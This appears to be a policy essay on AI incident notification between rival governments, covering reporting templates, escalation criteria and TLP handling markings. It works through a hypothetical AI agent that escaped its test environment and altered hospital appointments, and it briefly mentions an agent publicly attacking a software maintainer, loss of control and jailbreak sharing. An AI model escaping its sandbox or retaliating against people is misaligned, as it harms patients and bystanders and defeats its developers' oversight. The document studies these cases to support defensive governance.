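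A more serious problem is that State B receives the benefit while State A bears the strategic cost. If State A counted harm abroad at half its value and its own costs in full, the benefit B on day 16 would fall to $1 million, and State A would withhold the setting even after the fix. A government that expects to need warnings from its neighbours has a selfish reason to count their losses more fully. Any agreed rule would need to specify this weighting. Otherwise, two honest governments could apply the rule to the same fact and reach opposite decisions.

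### What to record and what to send

The officials can sort only the facts that somebody has recorded. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on the views of 23 experts from universities and industry to examine what a report on an AI agent incident should contain. They focused mainly on attacks on agents, but they think the same description could serve for incidents that an agent causes, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

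The list has 17 items in three groups. One group covers what the agent did, including the messages between agent and user, the model's reasoning text, the data the agent read and changed, the sources of its outside data, and how much autonomy the designers allowed it and how much it exercised. Another covers the agent's powers, such as the tools available to it, the tools it used, its actions on the operating system, its identity and permissions, and the chain of people or agents that gave it the task. The third covers systems in which several agents work together, and includes the planned and actual arrangement of the agents and all messages between them.

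Nearly all of this belongs in the technical annex or stays with the developer. The list includes authentication tokens, the digital keys an agent uses to access other systems. An investigator needs a record of them to establish whose permissions the agent was using, but anyone who received a live token in a notification could use it too. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a developer logs from the information disclosed in a report, but they don't specify how to draw the line. They want extensive logging because an agent's working context may vanish when the agent stops. The EU's AI Act requires logs, kept for at least six months, but it prescribes no specific fields for an agent's tool calls, memory or delegation of tasks.

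They also describe a way to abuse reporting. An attacker could target a system whose owner must report incidents, purely to get confidential information disclosed in the report. States could do the same to each other. If State A always explained its developers' failures in full, a hostile intelligence service would have a reason to provoke a failure.

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that reports in a standard form use fixed categories instead of free text, and they suggest different levels of detail for publication, for reproducing the incident and for use in court. The categories have to be fine enough to show how incidents differ, but coarse enough that each contains a fair number of reports, because a rare combination of categories can identify the organisation involved.

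Suppose a public database holds 300 AI incidents from one year. The category "disruption of an essential service" might contain 40 of them, and "disruption of health care" nine. The category "disruption of health care by an agent that left a test environment" would contain only the hospital case, and anyone who had read news coverage of it could name the developer. But the broader categories would not help an engineer who wanted to know how often agents leave test environments.

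Statistical methods offer only partial protection. Differential privacy adds random noise to published totals so that nobody can infer a single record, but the noise tends to obscure rare categories, which may matter most for safety. Publishing only totals may still let someone infer details of a competitor's incident by submitting carefully designed reports and comparing them with the totals.

Coarse categories would do little to disguise individual incidents in a channel between two governments. The channel might carry only a handful of notifications a year, so almost any category would contain only one case. State B also knows which of its hospitals failed. Broad categories are useful for yearly statistics, but an urgent notification has to be specific, so it has to be protected by limiting who reads it.

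### De-identification in European aviation

Aviation has long removed names from incident reports while keeping the details others need. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others to report dangerous events within 72 hours of learning of them. It defines two degrees of removal. Disidentified information contains no personal data, such as names and addresses. Anonymisation also removes the names of organisations and any other detail from which a reader could infer who was involved.

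National authorities must never record personal details in their databases, but the records still contain the aircraft's registration and serial number, the call sign, the operator and a written narrative. A colleague at the airline could probably use these to work out who was flying. In the regulation's preamble, the European Union calls for complete and accurate data because analysis of poor data can misdirect safety work.

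Access then depends on the reader, much as in a tiered design. Aviation regulators and accident investigators within the Union can see the full records in a central database. Manufacturers, airlines and foreign aviation authorities must apply, and they receive only what the purpose of their request strictly requires. If the information does not concern their own equipment, operations or field, they normally receive it aggregated or anonymised, and must justify any request for more in writing. The public gets a safety review with anonymised totals at least once a year. When a national authority finds a problem that may require action in another member state, it must forward the relevant information as soon as possible.

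Names are removed mainly so that people will keep reporting. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that few systems achieve both learning and accountability, because the two aims often require opposite designs. The European rules prioritize learning. Authorities may not use the reports to assign blame, and employers may not punish staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Pustozerova and colleagues cite these rules as evidence that reporting can be mandatory and still protect those who report. They contrast this with the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about exposing intellectual property contributed to under-reporting.

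State A can borrow part of this by omitting the engineer's name, which does not harm State B and makes the next engineer more likely to speak up. The omission also fits Karson and Koh's proposal to exclude attribution. But State A cannot hide its own identity from State B, so its government faces the full embarrassment that an airline or a pilot can partly avoid.

The aviation rules were also designed for honest mistakes, and their tests for access depend on the reader's purpose and field of work. They would not stop an AI developer with a legitimate interest from receiving the exact setting before day 12, so State A would still have to ask whether the fact could help someone repeat the harm. The test of whether the information concerns the reader's own equipment is more useful. If State D asked about the incident because its hospitals ran the same scheduling software, State A could send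 it the version number and the symptoms. A country that did not use the software would receive the public summary.

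## What the first message to another government must contain

State A's officials could sort the facts of the hospital incident thoroughly because 30 hours had passed and the developer's engineers had just found the cause. The hospitals in State B needed a warning much earlier. A first message has to go out while investigators still lack most of the facts, so governments should decide beforehand what kind of event requires one and which few facts it must contain.

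### When to send it

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and wrote some. The team, at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, drew on European and Californian AI law and on the rules of other industries, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria. Officials go through them in order:

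1. Was an AI system a cause of the incident? If not, they discard it. If the evidence is thin, they keep it under review while they look for more.
2. Is the system in scope? Gomez and colleagues exclude no field, not even military use.
3. Has a model given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or has a system escaped its developer's control? In any of these cases, they escalate at once.
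4. Does the incident belong to a pattern? If so, they assess the combined harm of the related incidents.
5. Has the harm reached either of the top two levels on a five-level scale? If so, they escalate.
6. Do countries need to work together to contain the spread? If so, they escalate.
7. Will permanent harm have consequences in other countries? If so, they escalate.
8. Did a near miss or hazard reveal a danger that others may share? If so, they send an alert. Otherwise, they discard the incident.

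Escalating means mobilising an international response, while an alert only shares information or offers help. Either would require a government to write to its neighbours, so the first messages would differ mainly in urgency.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome changed. They escalated five incidents: a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two others led to alerts. In one, researchers got into an exposed database of the agent platform Moltbook in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million authentication tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected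 its work.

Gomez and colleagues discarded the remaining three cases, including an alleged plot to use ricin in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Their first criterion seems to keep such a case under review, so the outcome depends a good deal on judgement. They accept that other assessors might have decided differently. They also wrote the criteria themselves and assessed only ten cases, which can expose gaps in the rules but cannot establish how reliably a duty officer would apply them at night.

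The most useful finding for a first message is that some laws count an event as an incident only if harm is confirmed. In its review of definitions, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes California's SB 53, under which the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The developer is likely to notice the theft first, but it can't confirm any harm because it can't see what the thieves do afterwards. By the time someone else can confirm harm, it may be too late to stop the weights from spreading. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) says the third criterion includes immediate triggers because there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from the first event to the harm.

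Early triggers will produce some false alarms, and a government that has received several will probably take the next message less seriously. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but early triggers still seem worthwhile for the three dangers on their list, because a government can withdraw a mistaken warning but can't undo a theft of weights.

The five escalated cases do not fit well in the channel that Karson and Koh propose for the United States and China. Three involved state-backed groups, whose attacks Karson and Koh would handle elsewhere, and the other two emerged from the conduct or experiences of many users rather than from a single urgent event. The immediate triggers fit the channel much better, since Karson and Koh also want notices about stolen weights and loss of control. Two governments could start with those triggers and leave the harder criteria for later.

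The hospital incident meets the third criterion as soon as the developer discovers, at hour 9, that its agent has left the test environment. State A does not need to know whether a cancelled appointment has hurt anyone, which State B's hospitals might take days to find out. But State A's government can act only if the developer tells it about the incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them.

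### What the nuclear convention requires

Governments faced the same problem after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) followed five months later, and China signed it the day the agency's General Conference adopted it. The convention requires a state to give notice, without waiting for confirmed harm, if an accident has released radioactive material or is likely to, and if the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could affect another country's safety.

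The state must immediately report the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly supply whatever information it has on the eight items in Article 5. Most of these items have a recognisable counterpart for AI.

| Item | Nuclear accident | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Time, exact location where appropriate, and nature | When it began, which services and places it affects, and what kind of event it is |
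| (b) | Facility or activity involved | The AI product and version, or the activity, such as a test |
| (c) | Assumed or established cause, and likely development | Broad type of cause, if known, and whether the trouble is likely to spread |
| (d) | General characteristics of the release, including its quantity and composition | What has got out, such as an agent or a set of weights, how many copies exist and what they can broadly do |
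| (e) | Weather and water conditions needed for a forecast | Shared software and services through which the trouble could spread |
| (f) | Results of environmental monitoring | What staff and engineers observe on affected systems |
| (g) | Protective measures taken or planned off site | Steps that operators have taken, and steps that others should take |
| (h) | Predicted behaviour of the release over time | Whether the trouble may resume, and under what conditions |

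The AI counterparts of (e) and (h) are the weakest. Meteorologists in several countries can forecast where the wind will carry a radioactive release, and physicists know how fast each substance decays. State A has no comparable record of who uses a given program, since only the supplier may know its customers, and nobody can calculate what an escaped AI agent will do next. A state reporting honestly would often have to leave both items open in its first message.

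The wording of (c) is helpful because it lets a state report a cause that it only assumes. It also covers only what is "relevant to the transboundary release", so a state can reasonably omit reactor details that make no difference abroad. An AI agreement could adopt the same limit. State B would then learn that the agent came from a test, which explains the connections in its hospitals' records, without learning which setting let it out.

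The state must add to the information at appropriate intervals, including when the emergency ends, and answer an affected country's requests for more as promptly as it reasonably can. Each country must also name a contact point that is always available.

Article 5(3) lets recipients use the detailed information without restriction unless the notifying state provided it in confidence. This exception does not cover the immediate notice, which the Agency must forward at once to its members and any other state that may be affected. The Convention therefore already separates an open notice from details that a state may protect, but it does not define what "in confidence" allows. The Agency must also pass the details to any member that requests them, and the Convention states no exception for confidential details.

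The confidentiality exception is worth copying for AI, but making messages open by default is risky. If State A forgot to claim confidence, State B could publish the list of vulnerable hospitals. It would be safer to restrict the detailed message unless the originator marks it as open.

Officials can reuse a list like this without renegotiating it. *Information which should be provided by the People's Republic of China*, an appendix on major accidents at the Daya Bay nuclear power station, lists what China should tell Hong Kong, repeating the Article 5 items almost word for word.

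### A form agreed in advance

With only a list of topics, an official must still write the message from scratch, and the recipient must translate whatever wording the official chose. The United States and the Soviet Union largely solved this problem for arms control. According to the U.S. State Department, each country set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its capital under a September 1987 agreement, with a dedicated link between them, and the centers began work on 1 April 1988.

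The U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes how the American center handles messages. Each piece of information that a treaty requires has a matching format with standard language and a fixed structure. An agency submits a draft, a watch officer proofreads it against the format and the treaty, other staff review it, and the center transmits it within the required time. The United States always sends its notices in English and leaves translation to the recipient. Because the phrases are standard, a computer can translate some incoming notices. If one is urgent, the watch officer telephones the relevant military and intelligence agencies before the written version is ready.

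The center also has officers working in three eight-hour shifts to read the messages, and one who is qualified in Russian must always be on duty. An AI channel would similarly need someone who reads Chinese on duty in Washington and someone who reads English on duty in Beijing at all hours. The U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* lists six languages in which officers translate and transmit notices, but Chinese is not one of them.

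Gottemoeller and Zhukov, in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, argue that such centres suit any agreement that includes data exchange and notification, and they encourage China, Britain and France to set up their own. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) treats the 1988 agreement on notices of missile launches as a model of technical cooperation that has survived extreme political tension. Two more ambitious plans, a joint data centre and a more intrusive system of notices before and after launches, failed because of disputes over trust and missile defence. This history favours a form with few fields for the first message.

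Missile test notices are an imperfect model because a country planning a test knows the relevant facts before it writes the notice, while the sender of an AI incident notice is still finding them out. The form therefore needs a way to express uncertainty and at least one open field for symptoms that nobody foresaw.

A message from 11 September 2001 shows how little an unplanned notice may need to contain. The attack on the Pentagon had cut normal military communications with Moscow, and the United States was raising the alert level of its forces. Time reports that the United States told the Russian defence ministry the new level, DEFCON 3, and added, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations." Russia learned what had changed, broadly why, and that it was not the target. But Russian officials could check the explanation on television. State A's neighbours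 could not confirm a failed test inside a company that way, so State A's message needs facts that they can compare with their own records.

Karson and Koh suggest that the United States and China could base a template partly on the OECD's common reporting framework. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the framework's 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country and the action taken are optional. The mandatory criteria may be enough for policymakers who study incidents later, but a hospital could not search its records without a date.

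The framework also has an optional field for steps to reproduce the incident, which are almost by definition hazardous detail. Perset and colleagues expect others to adapt the list of fields, and rival governments should remove this one from the first message altogether, because an official in a hurry tends to fill in every field on a form.

### Known, estimated or unknown

Sidhu and colleagues propose five principles for AI incident reports. They wrote them for developers, users and others who report to an outside body, but the principles apply almost unchanged to reports between governments.

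Reports should be iterative, with each one labelled as initial, follow-up or final and given a reference number that links it to the others. They should be pragmatic, requiring only what the sender can reasonably provide in an initial report. They should be unambiguous, with precisely worded questions, and analysable, so that a computer can read them and investigators can compare incidents later. Above all, they should be "epistemically transparent", which means the sender must mark what is known, what is estimated and what is unknown.

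Labelling each statement as known or estimated helps recipients decide how to act. If State A reports as known that the agent has stopped, hospitals can reconnect their scheduling systems and begin repairs, but if that is only an estimate, they should probably keep the systems disconnected. The labels also make an early message easier to approve, since an official who labels a number as an estimate can correct it the next day without appearing to have lied.

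The template from Sidhu and colleagues includes the three options for dates, the number of people affected and economic damage. A government would need them just as much for descriptions and judgements, such as whether the incident looks deliberate.

Notifications between rivals need a fourth mark, "withheld". A blank entry could mean that State A does not know the answer, that the question does not apply, or that State A prefers not to answer. If State A wrote "unknown" about something it knew and State B found out, State B would have reason to doubt every later "unknown". Writing "withheld" reveals that State A has something to hide and may invite questions, but State A can answer them without defending a false statement.

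The form should ask separately whether the cause of the incident is still active and whether the harm continues. The template defines an incident's end as the date on which the systems involved return to normal functioning. In the hospital case, the developer stops the agent at hour 9, but patients still have the wrong appointments. If the form had only one box for "ended", one official would write "yes" and another would write "no".

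### The minimum fields

The minimum actionable content of a message is the least information that lets a recipient take a useful protective step. Nine fields are enough, and the recipient needs each one for a particular purpose.

| Field | What the recipient could not do without it |
|---|---|
| Time it began, with time zone | Choose a backup from before the trouble, or know which records to search |
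| Observed symptoms | Recognise the same trouble at home |
| Systems and places affected | Decide whom to warn first |
| Severity | Decide how many people to call in, and whether to interrupt other work |
| Whether it continues | Choose between stopping the trouble and repairing the damage |
| Whether it looks deliberate | Judge whether to expect an intelligent opponent, and avoid treating an accident as an attack |
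| Protective steps | Act before its own engineers have studied the case |
| Contact | Ask a question, or report that the advice has failed |
| Time of the next update | Tell whether silence means that there is no news or that the link has failed |

Two honest governments will disagree most easily about the severity field. Gomez and colleagues cite a comparison in which a language model's severity ratings differed from people's in 20 per cent of cases, which they consider too unreliable for operational decisions. A first message should therefore give quantities that anyone can check, such as the number of hospitals affected and the length of the disruption. Where the full harm is uncertain, it should include the worst case the evidence allows. Gomez and colleagues recommend this for irreversible harm, because a government that starts with a low estimate may lose the chance to act.

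The field for deliberateness is more contentious. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria because investigators can rarely establish it early and a dangerous incident needs a response either way. They compare this with the international health rules, which apply to both natural and deliberate outbreaks. That is a good reason to decide whether to send a message without considering intent. But once State A has decided to send one, including its view of intent may prevent a serious mistake. State B's engineers will see strangers connecting to 40 hospitals from addresses in State A, and could reasonably suspect an attack by State A's government.

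The field is also compatible with Karson and Koh's exclusion of attribution, as long as it has no space for names. "Signs of deliberate misuse" warns the recipient that someone may adapt to its defences, without accusing any person or government.

Other facts can go in a follow-up report. State B can restore its bookings without knowing the model's architecture, the developer's name or the number of engineers on the case, but these details may become useful when investigators compare incidents.

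### The first message about the hospitals

Suppose the disruption began at 06:00 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and the developer stopped the agent at 15:00. State A's contact point sends the message below at 18:00, twelve hours after the start and eighteen hours before the engineers find the cause.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Initial report, reference A-001, day 1, 18:00 UTC | Known |
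| Time | Changes began at 06:00 UTC and stopped at 15:00 UTC on day 1 | Known |
| Symptoms | Appointments have new dates or have disappeared, and nobody on the hospital staff changed them | Known |
| Systems | Scheduling software, with product name and version in attachment 1 | Known |
| | Whether other versions are at risk | Unknown |
| Places | 40 hospitals in State B, listed in attachment 1 | Known |
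| Severity | About 6,000 changed appointments, possibly as many as 9,000 | Estimated |
| | Injury to patients | Unknown |
| Does it continue? | The developer has stopped the AI agent that made the changes | Known |
| | No other copy of the agent is running | Estimated |
| | Many bookings are still wrong | Known |
| Does it look deliberate? | No. The agent was under test in State A, and there is no sign that anyone directed it at hospitals | Estimated |
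| Cause | The agent left its test environment | Known |
| | How it got out | Unknown |
| Name of the model | An unreleased model that no hospital uses | Withheld |
| Protective steps | Compare bookings with a backup from before 06:00 UTC. Telephone patients who have urgent appointments in the next two days. Disconnect the software if unexplained changes resume. Search for connections from the addresses in attachment 2 | Advice |
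| Contact | Duty engineer, by telephone or secure email at any hour, in English or State B's language | Known |
| Next update | Day 2, 06:00 UTC, even if there is nothing new | Commitment |

The message is about a page long, and State C receives the same one, except that it lists State C's 12 hospitals. State A includes two entries beyond the minimum. It gives the cause to explain why an AI agent from its territory was in the hospitals, and it names the model because State B would certainly ask.

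State B can verify part of the account by searching its hospitals' records for the listed addresses and checking that the connections stopped at 15:00. If they did, this establishes that State A has described the visible part of the incident accurately, though not that the test was innocent. If connections continued after 15:00, State B would know within minutes to call the duty engineer.

The message contains no instruction for other AI developers. At hour 12, nobody knows whether the fault lies in one laboratory's installation or in software that many laboratories use. State A could advise every developer to disconnect its test environments as a precaution, but that would be a disruptive step to request on very little evidence. It can add the instruction later if the engineers find a shared flaw.

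### When to leave out the cause

Sidhu and colleagues leave open how much causal information an initial report should include. Under the European Commission's form, the initial report gives only a likely cause and the final report gives the definitive one, while the OECD's framework includes detailed categories from the start. In their own template, Sidhu and colleagues tell reporters to describe what the system visibly did without explaining it. A separate entry covers suspected factors and allows "unknown" as an answer. This separation is sensible because it keeps a wrong guess about the cause from distorting the description of what the system did.

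State A can leave the cause out of the first message if the protective step is the same for every plausible cause. For example, State B's hospitals should restore their bookings from a backup whether a faulty agent, a criminal or a careless engineer changed them.

The same symptoms can also call for opposite responses. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, a case that Gomez and colleagues discuss. Operators who knew only that computers were crashing might have suspected an attack and hurried to install the latest security software, which was causing the crashes. If attackers had instead been exploiting an old flaw, installing the latest update might have been the right response. A recipient in this position needs to know the category of cause, "faulty update" or "attack on an old version", but not the mechanism. Those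 few words would give an imitator little help.

Sometimes a warning is unhelpful because it describes the symptoms too vaguely. Suppose a medical assistant recommends wrong doses only for patients who take two particular drugs together. Doctors told only that "some recommendations are wrong" could either abandon the product or ignore the warning, since every medical tool makes some mistakes. They need to know which two drugs are involved, and the developer can report that without knowing why the model fails.

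A symptom report is useless when there are no symptoms abroad. If thieves copy a model's weights, State B's computers behave normally until someone uses the model against them. State B would also see no early symptoms if a model had helped someone plan a biological weapon. Gomez and colleagues include both among the dangers they want escalated immediately, so a form built around symptoms would fail in some of the most urgent cases. The message would instead have to describe what has got out, following item (d) of the IAEA convention: what was stolen, whether copies are spreading, and which kinds of misuse to watch for.

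In the hospital case, State A could withhold its model's hacking scores. If the model's weights had leaked, however, State B would need at least a broad description of what the model could do to decide which systems to protect. State A would then have to reveal some of the capability it would most like to hide, but a description such as "can find flaws in common banking software" would help State B more than a table of test results.

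If State A knows neither the cause nor its category, and the right step depends on that information, it should still send the message and mark the entry "unknown". It can at least ask State B to preserve its logs, which may be some of the best evidence left once the agent has stopped.

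## Marking a message so that recipients know how far it may go

State B's duty officer cannot restore a hospital's bookings, so the officer has to pass on parts of State A's first message within minutes. Hospital staff need the incident's symptoms and the advice about backups. But the message also lists 40 hospitals that an AI agent entered, and the officer needs to know whether that list may go to a contractor, a minister or the army. State A can settle this in advance with a handling marking, a label that limits how far recipients may pass information on or how they may use it.

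### The Traffic Light Protocol

Cybersecurity teams mostly use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels for information that is sensitive but not classified. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the standard. The guide *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists version 2.0, approved in August 2022, as current. The definitions below come from the standard itself, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

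| Label | Who may receive the information | When a source would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the source gave it, such as those present at a meeting | Others could not act on it without serious risk to someone's privacy, reputation or operations |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | As for AMBER, but the source wants to exclude clients |
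| TLP:AMBER | People in the organisation, and its clients, who need to know | Recipients need help to act on it, but wider sharing is risky |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | It would make a wider group more aware |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | There is little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

FIRST defines an organisation as a group with formal membership whose members follow common policies. An organisation's clients are those who receive cybersecurity services from it, and for a team with national responsibility they include its "stakeholders and constituents". A community is a looser group with shared goals and informal trust, and can be as large as all the cybersecurity practitioners in a country. If the source does not name the community, recipients assume that it includes everyone who works in cyber defence. State A should therefore name the community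 it means whenever it marks anything GREEN.

Only the source can widen a marking, so a recipient who wants to share more broadly needs its explicit permission. Recipients must also follow any extra restrictions the source has added. They can narrow a marking, and sometimes should. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, advises an agency that passes AMBER information to its clients to re-mark it AMBER+STRICT. Otherwise the clients could pass it to their own clients, who could do the same, and AMBER would soon be no different from GREEN.

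One message can carry several labels. In an email, the sender puts each label directly before the text it covers and, where necessary, marks where that text ends. (Intelligence services similarly use tearlines to separate the part of a report that may be shared more widely.) In a document, the label also goes in the header and footer of every page. FIRST prohibits translating the labels, so a Chinese version of a message would still have "TLP:AMBER" in Latin letters.

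TLP is a convention between parties who trust each other. FIRST does not regard it as a formal classification scheme and did not design it to set rules for encryption or licensing. Someone who improperly forwards an AMBER email has broken a promise and usually stops receiving messages from the sender, whereas leaking a classified document can lead to prison. This informality is useful because a hospital technician with no security clearance can read an AMBER message. It also means that the labels work best between people who expect to need each other again.

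### Limits on use

TLP limits who sees information but barely restricts how they use it. Suppose State B gives the name of the hospitals' scheduling software only to intelligence officers inside one organisation, as AMBER+STRICT requires, and they use it to break into hospitals in a third country. State B has still respected the label.

Part of this gap concerns actions that an attacker might notice. If a bank blocks an attacker's address, the attacker learns that someone has discovered the address, and may change methods before other victims have looked for traces. The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) addresses this risk with a second set of colour labels. It appeared in 2016 in MISP, a platform on which security teams exchange data about malicious software, and OASIS's *STIX 2.1 PAP marking definition* (2022) provides a way to attach the labels to automated messages.

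The French cybersecurity agency uses both sets together. In the policy published by ANSSI (2022), the TLP colour governs sharing and the PAP colour governs use:

- PAP:RED allows work only on isolated systems, such as a search through copies of old logs.
- PAP:AMBER allows passive steps on live systems, such as looking for malicious code, but no contact with the attacker's equipment.
- PAP:GREEN also allows recipients to block traffic to or from the attacker.
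- PAP:CLEAR allows anything lawful.

ANSSI uses only eight of the sixteen possible pairs. It never combines TLP:CLEAR with PAP:RED, for instance, because asking everyone to be discreet would achieve little. An engineer trying to help could easily upload a suspicious file to a public analysis service, which may share it with strangers. Under ANSSI's *Frequently asked questions*, recipients may do this with PAP:GREEN information but not with PAP:AMBER.

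PAP would suit an AI incident in which criminals were still using a stolen model. It matters less in the hospital case, where the developer has stopped the agent and nobody is left to tip off. PAP does not cover the uses rival governments would worry about most, such as studying a failure to build a stronger model.

MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo (2019), in *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition*, a FIRST project, tried to put more of a sender's wishes into one machine-readable policy. The policy includes a TLP colour and five levels of permitted action, from none to any action the recipient chooses. It also covers encryption, resale, and the dates between which the policy applies. The restrictions do not expire unless the sender gives an end date.

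Two entries would be particularly useful between states. One specifies whether the recipient may name the provider, and so whether State B could announce that State A had warned it. The other specifies whether the recipient may notify affected parties. If it may, someone holding an AMBER message can give a victim only the part that concerns that victim. State B's officer could then tell each hospital that it was on the list without showing it the other 39 names.

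Even specialists find it hard to write such rules consistently. The framework's heading for RED information with permission to notify victims limits sharing to the original recipient and the victim, but the explanation beneath it also lets the recipient tell colleagues. A friendly company would ask which was right, but a rival government might choose the reading it preferred.

The companies that develop advanced AI have gone further and limited the purposes for which a recipient may use information. Under the agreement of March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive only in nine categories:

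- detecting threats
- developing models safely
- preparing for incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing safety guidance
- monitoring for misuse
- finding weaknesses in their own systems

A company that receives a jailbreak (a prompt that makes a model drop its safeguards) may therefore use it to test its own model or to generate training data to close a known safety gap. Using the jailbreak to win customers from the company whose model failed would fall outside all nine categories.

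The Frontier Model Forum worked for a year with its members' experts and lawyers to define what members would share under their information-sharing agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have since exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements, but its issue brief gives no examples, and the Forum is assessing its own programme.

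States could borrow the idea of permitted purposes, but the Forum's categories are too broad for rival states. "Threat detection" includes building profiles of hostile groups, which is intelligence work when governments do it. "Safety research" includes support for evaluating capabilities, and an American official would not want Beijing to learn about an American model's abilities under that heading. Purposes are also hard to check from outside, because an engineer learns the same things from a log whether the aim is to repair a hospital's defences or to defeat them.

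### What "organisation" means between governments

If an American agency marked a message AMBER+STRICT and sent it to Beijing, the recipient could reasonably take "organisation" to mean a ministry, the whole Chinese government or the Communist Party, since each has formal membership and common policies. The difficulty is acute for the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose staff serve both the state and the Party. FIRST expects an organisation to be no larger than an information-sharing group in most cases, which suggests it did not have a party-state in mind, but its definition does not exclude one.

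The American reading is narrower. CISA tells government staff not to take AMBER+STRICT information outside their "immediate agency" without permission. They may still use it to protect other bodies, as long as they do not share the document. Under plain AMBER, they may share information with constituents, regional governments and national security partner agencies that need to know. A Chinese official who sent an AMBER message to a civilian office in Washington should therefore expect that American intelligence agencies might read it without breaching the label.

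Even allies differ over the details. FIRST reserves RED for individuals, but ANSSI lets recipients circulate RED information within a legal entity. CISA advises organisations that outsource their cybersecurity to ask permission before showing AMBER information to the supplier, while ANSSI allows them to show it to any contractor who protects their systems. ANSSI applies its reading only to information it produces, which avoids some confusion. Two rivals would need to agree on one reading, because each would otherwise suspect the other of choosing whichever reading suited it.

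US national laboratories are a difficult case. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, while private contractors run most of the laboratories for the Energy Department. If CAISI received an AMBER+STRICT message from Beijing about a model that helped someone design a pathogen, it would need Beijing's permission to show the message to the laboratory scientists best able to judge it, and asking would reveal what worried the Americans.

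Private developers may or may not count as clients. CISA includes only stakeholders and constituents that have a legal agreement with it. By analogy, a developer that has a testing agreement with CAISI might qualify for an AMBER message, but one without an agreement would not, even if its model had the same flaw. In China, "constituents" could cover any company that the authorities supervise. An American originator who wanted to warn Chinese hospitals but not Chinese AI laboratories would have to add a sentence saying so, because no colour covers that restriction.

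### When the recipient's law overrides the label

The law of the receiving country overrides any TLP label. FIRST does not intend the labels to affect freedom-of-information law anywhere, and CISA says they do not override any legal duty. CISA cites, among other examples, a 2015 American law on cybersecurity information that required agencies to share certain threat indicators with one another. A foreign government would want to know whether an American agency had to treat a list of internet addresses as such indicators before sending it.

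To reassure people who gave it information, the Biden administration acknowledged in the White House's *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships* (2024) that the government had to be clearer about how it handles material shared under restrictions. The accompanying guidance, the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024), commits federal agencies to follow TLP markings "when not in conflict with existing law or policy". The commitment covers cybersecurity information that individuals, companies and other organisations share voluntarily. It does not mention foreign governments, and an AI incident may have nothing to do with cybersecurity, as when a medical model recommends dangerous doses.

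"Policy" is more worrying for a foreign sender than the law, which is more predictable, because an administration can change its policy quickly. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request records from a federal agency, and the agency cannot refuse because a record has a TLP label. It can refuse to release properly classified information, so an American official could probably protect State A's list of hospitals by classifying it, but then few hospital engineers could read it. The sender can reduce this problem by putting the list in a separate attachment, so that the recipient can classify the list and leave the advice unclassified.

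China's law creates a different conflict, because it requires disclosure to the state instead of to the public. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity measures in China* confirms that the rule has been in force since 1 September 2021. According to Cary and Del Rosso (2023) in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products, or in products they use, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. They cite the suspension of a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, which had failed to report a flaw in the widely used program Log4j, as a sign that the duty extends to other companies' software.

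According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the ministry expects a report to include the product's name, model and version, the technical characteristics of the flaw, and the harm it could do. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, notes that a supplier must also immediately tell the maker of any faulty component. This is usually good practice, but it too could breach a marking.

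According to Cary and Del Rosso, the ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and the national computer emergency team, whose database partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Intelligence officers can therefore get access to the reports, but this does not show that they have exploited any particular one. Microsoft judged that the rule had "likely" contributed to a rise in Chinese groups' use of previously unknown flaws, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft had less than a year of data.

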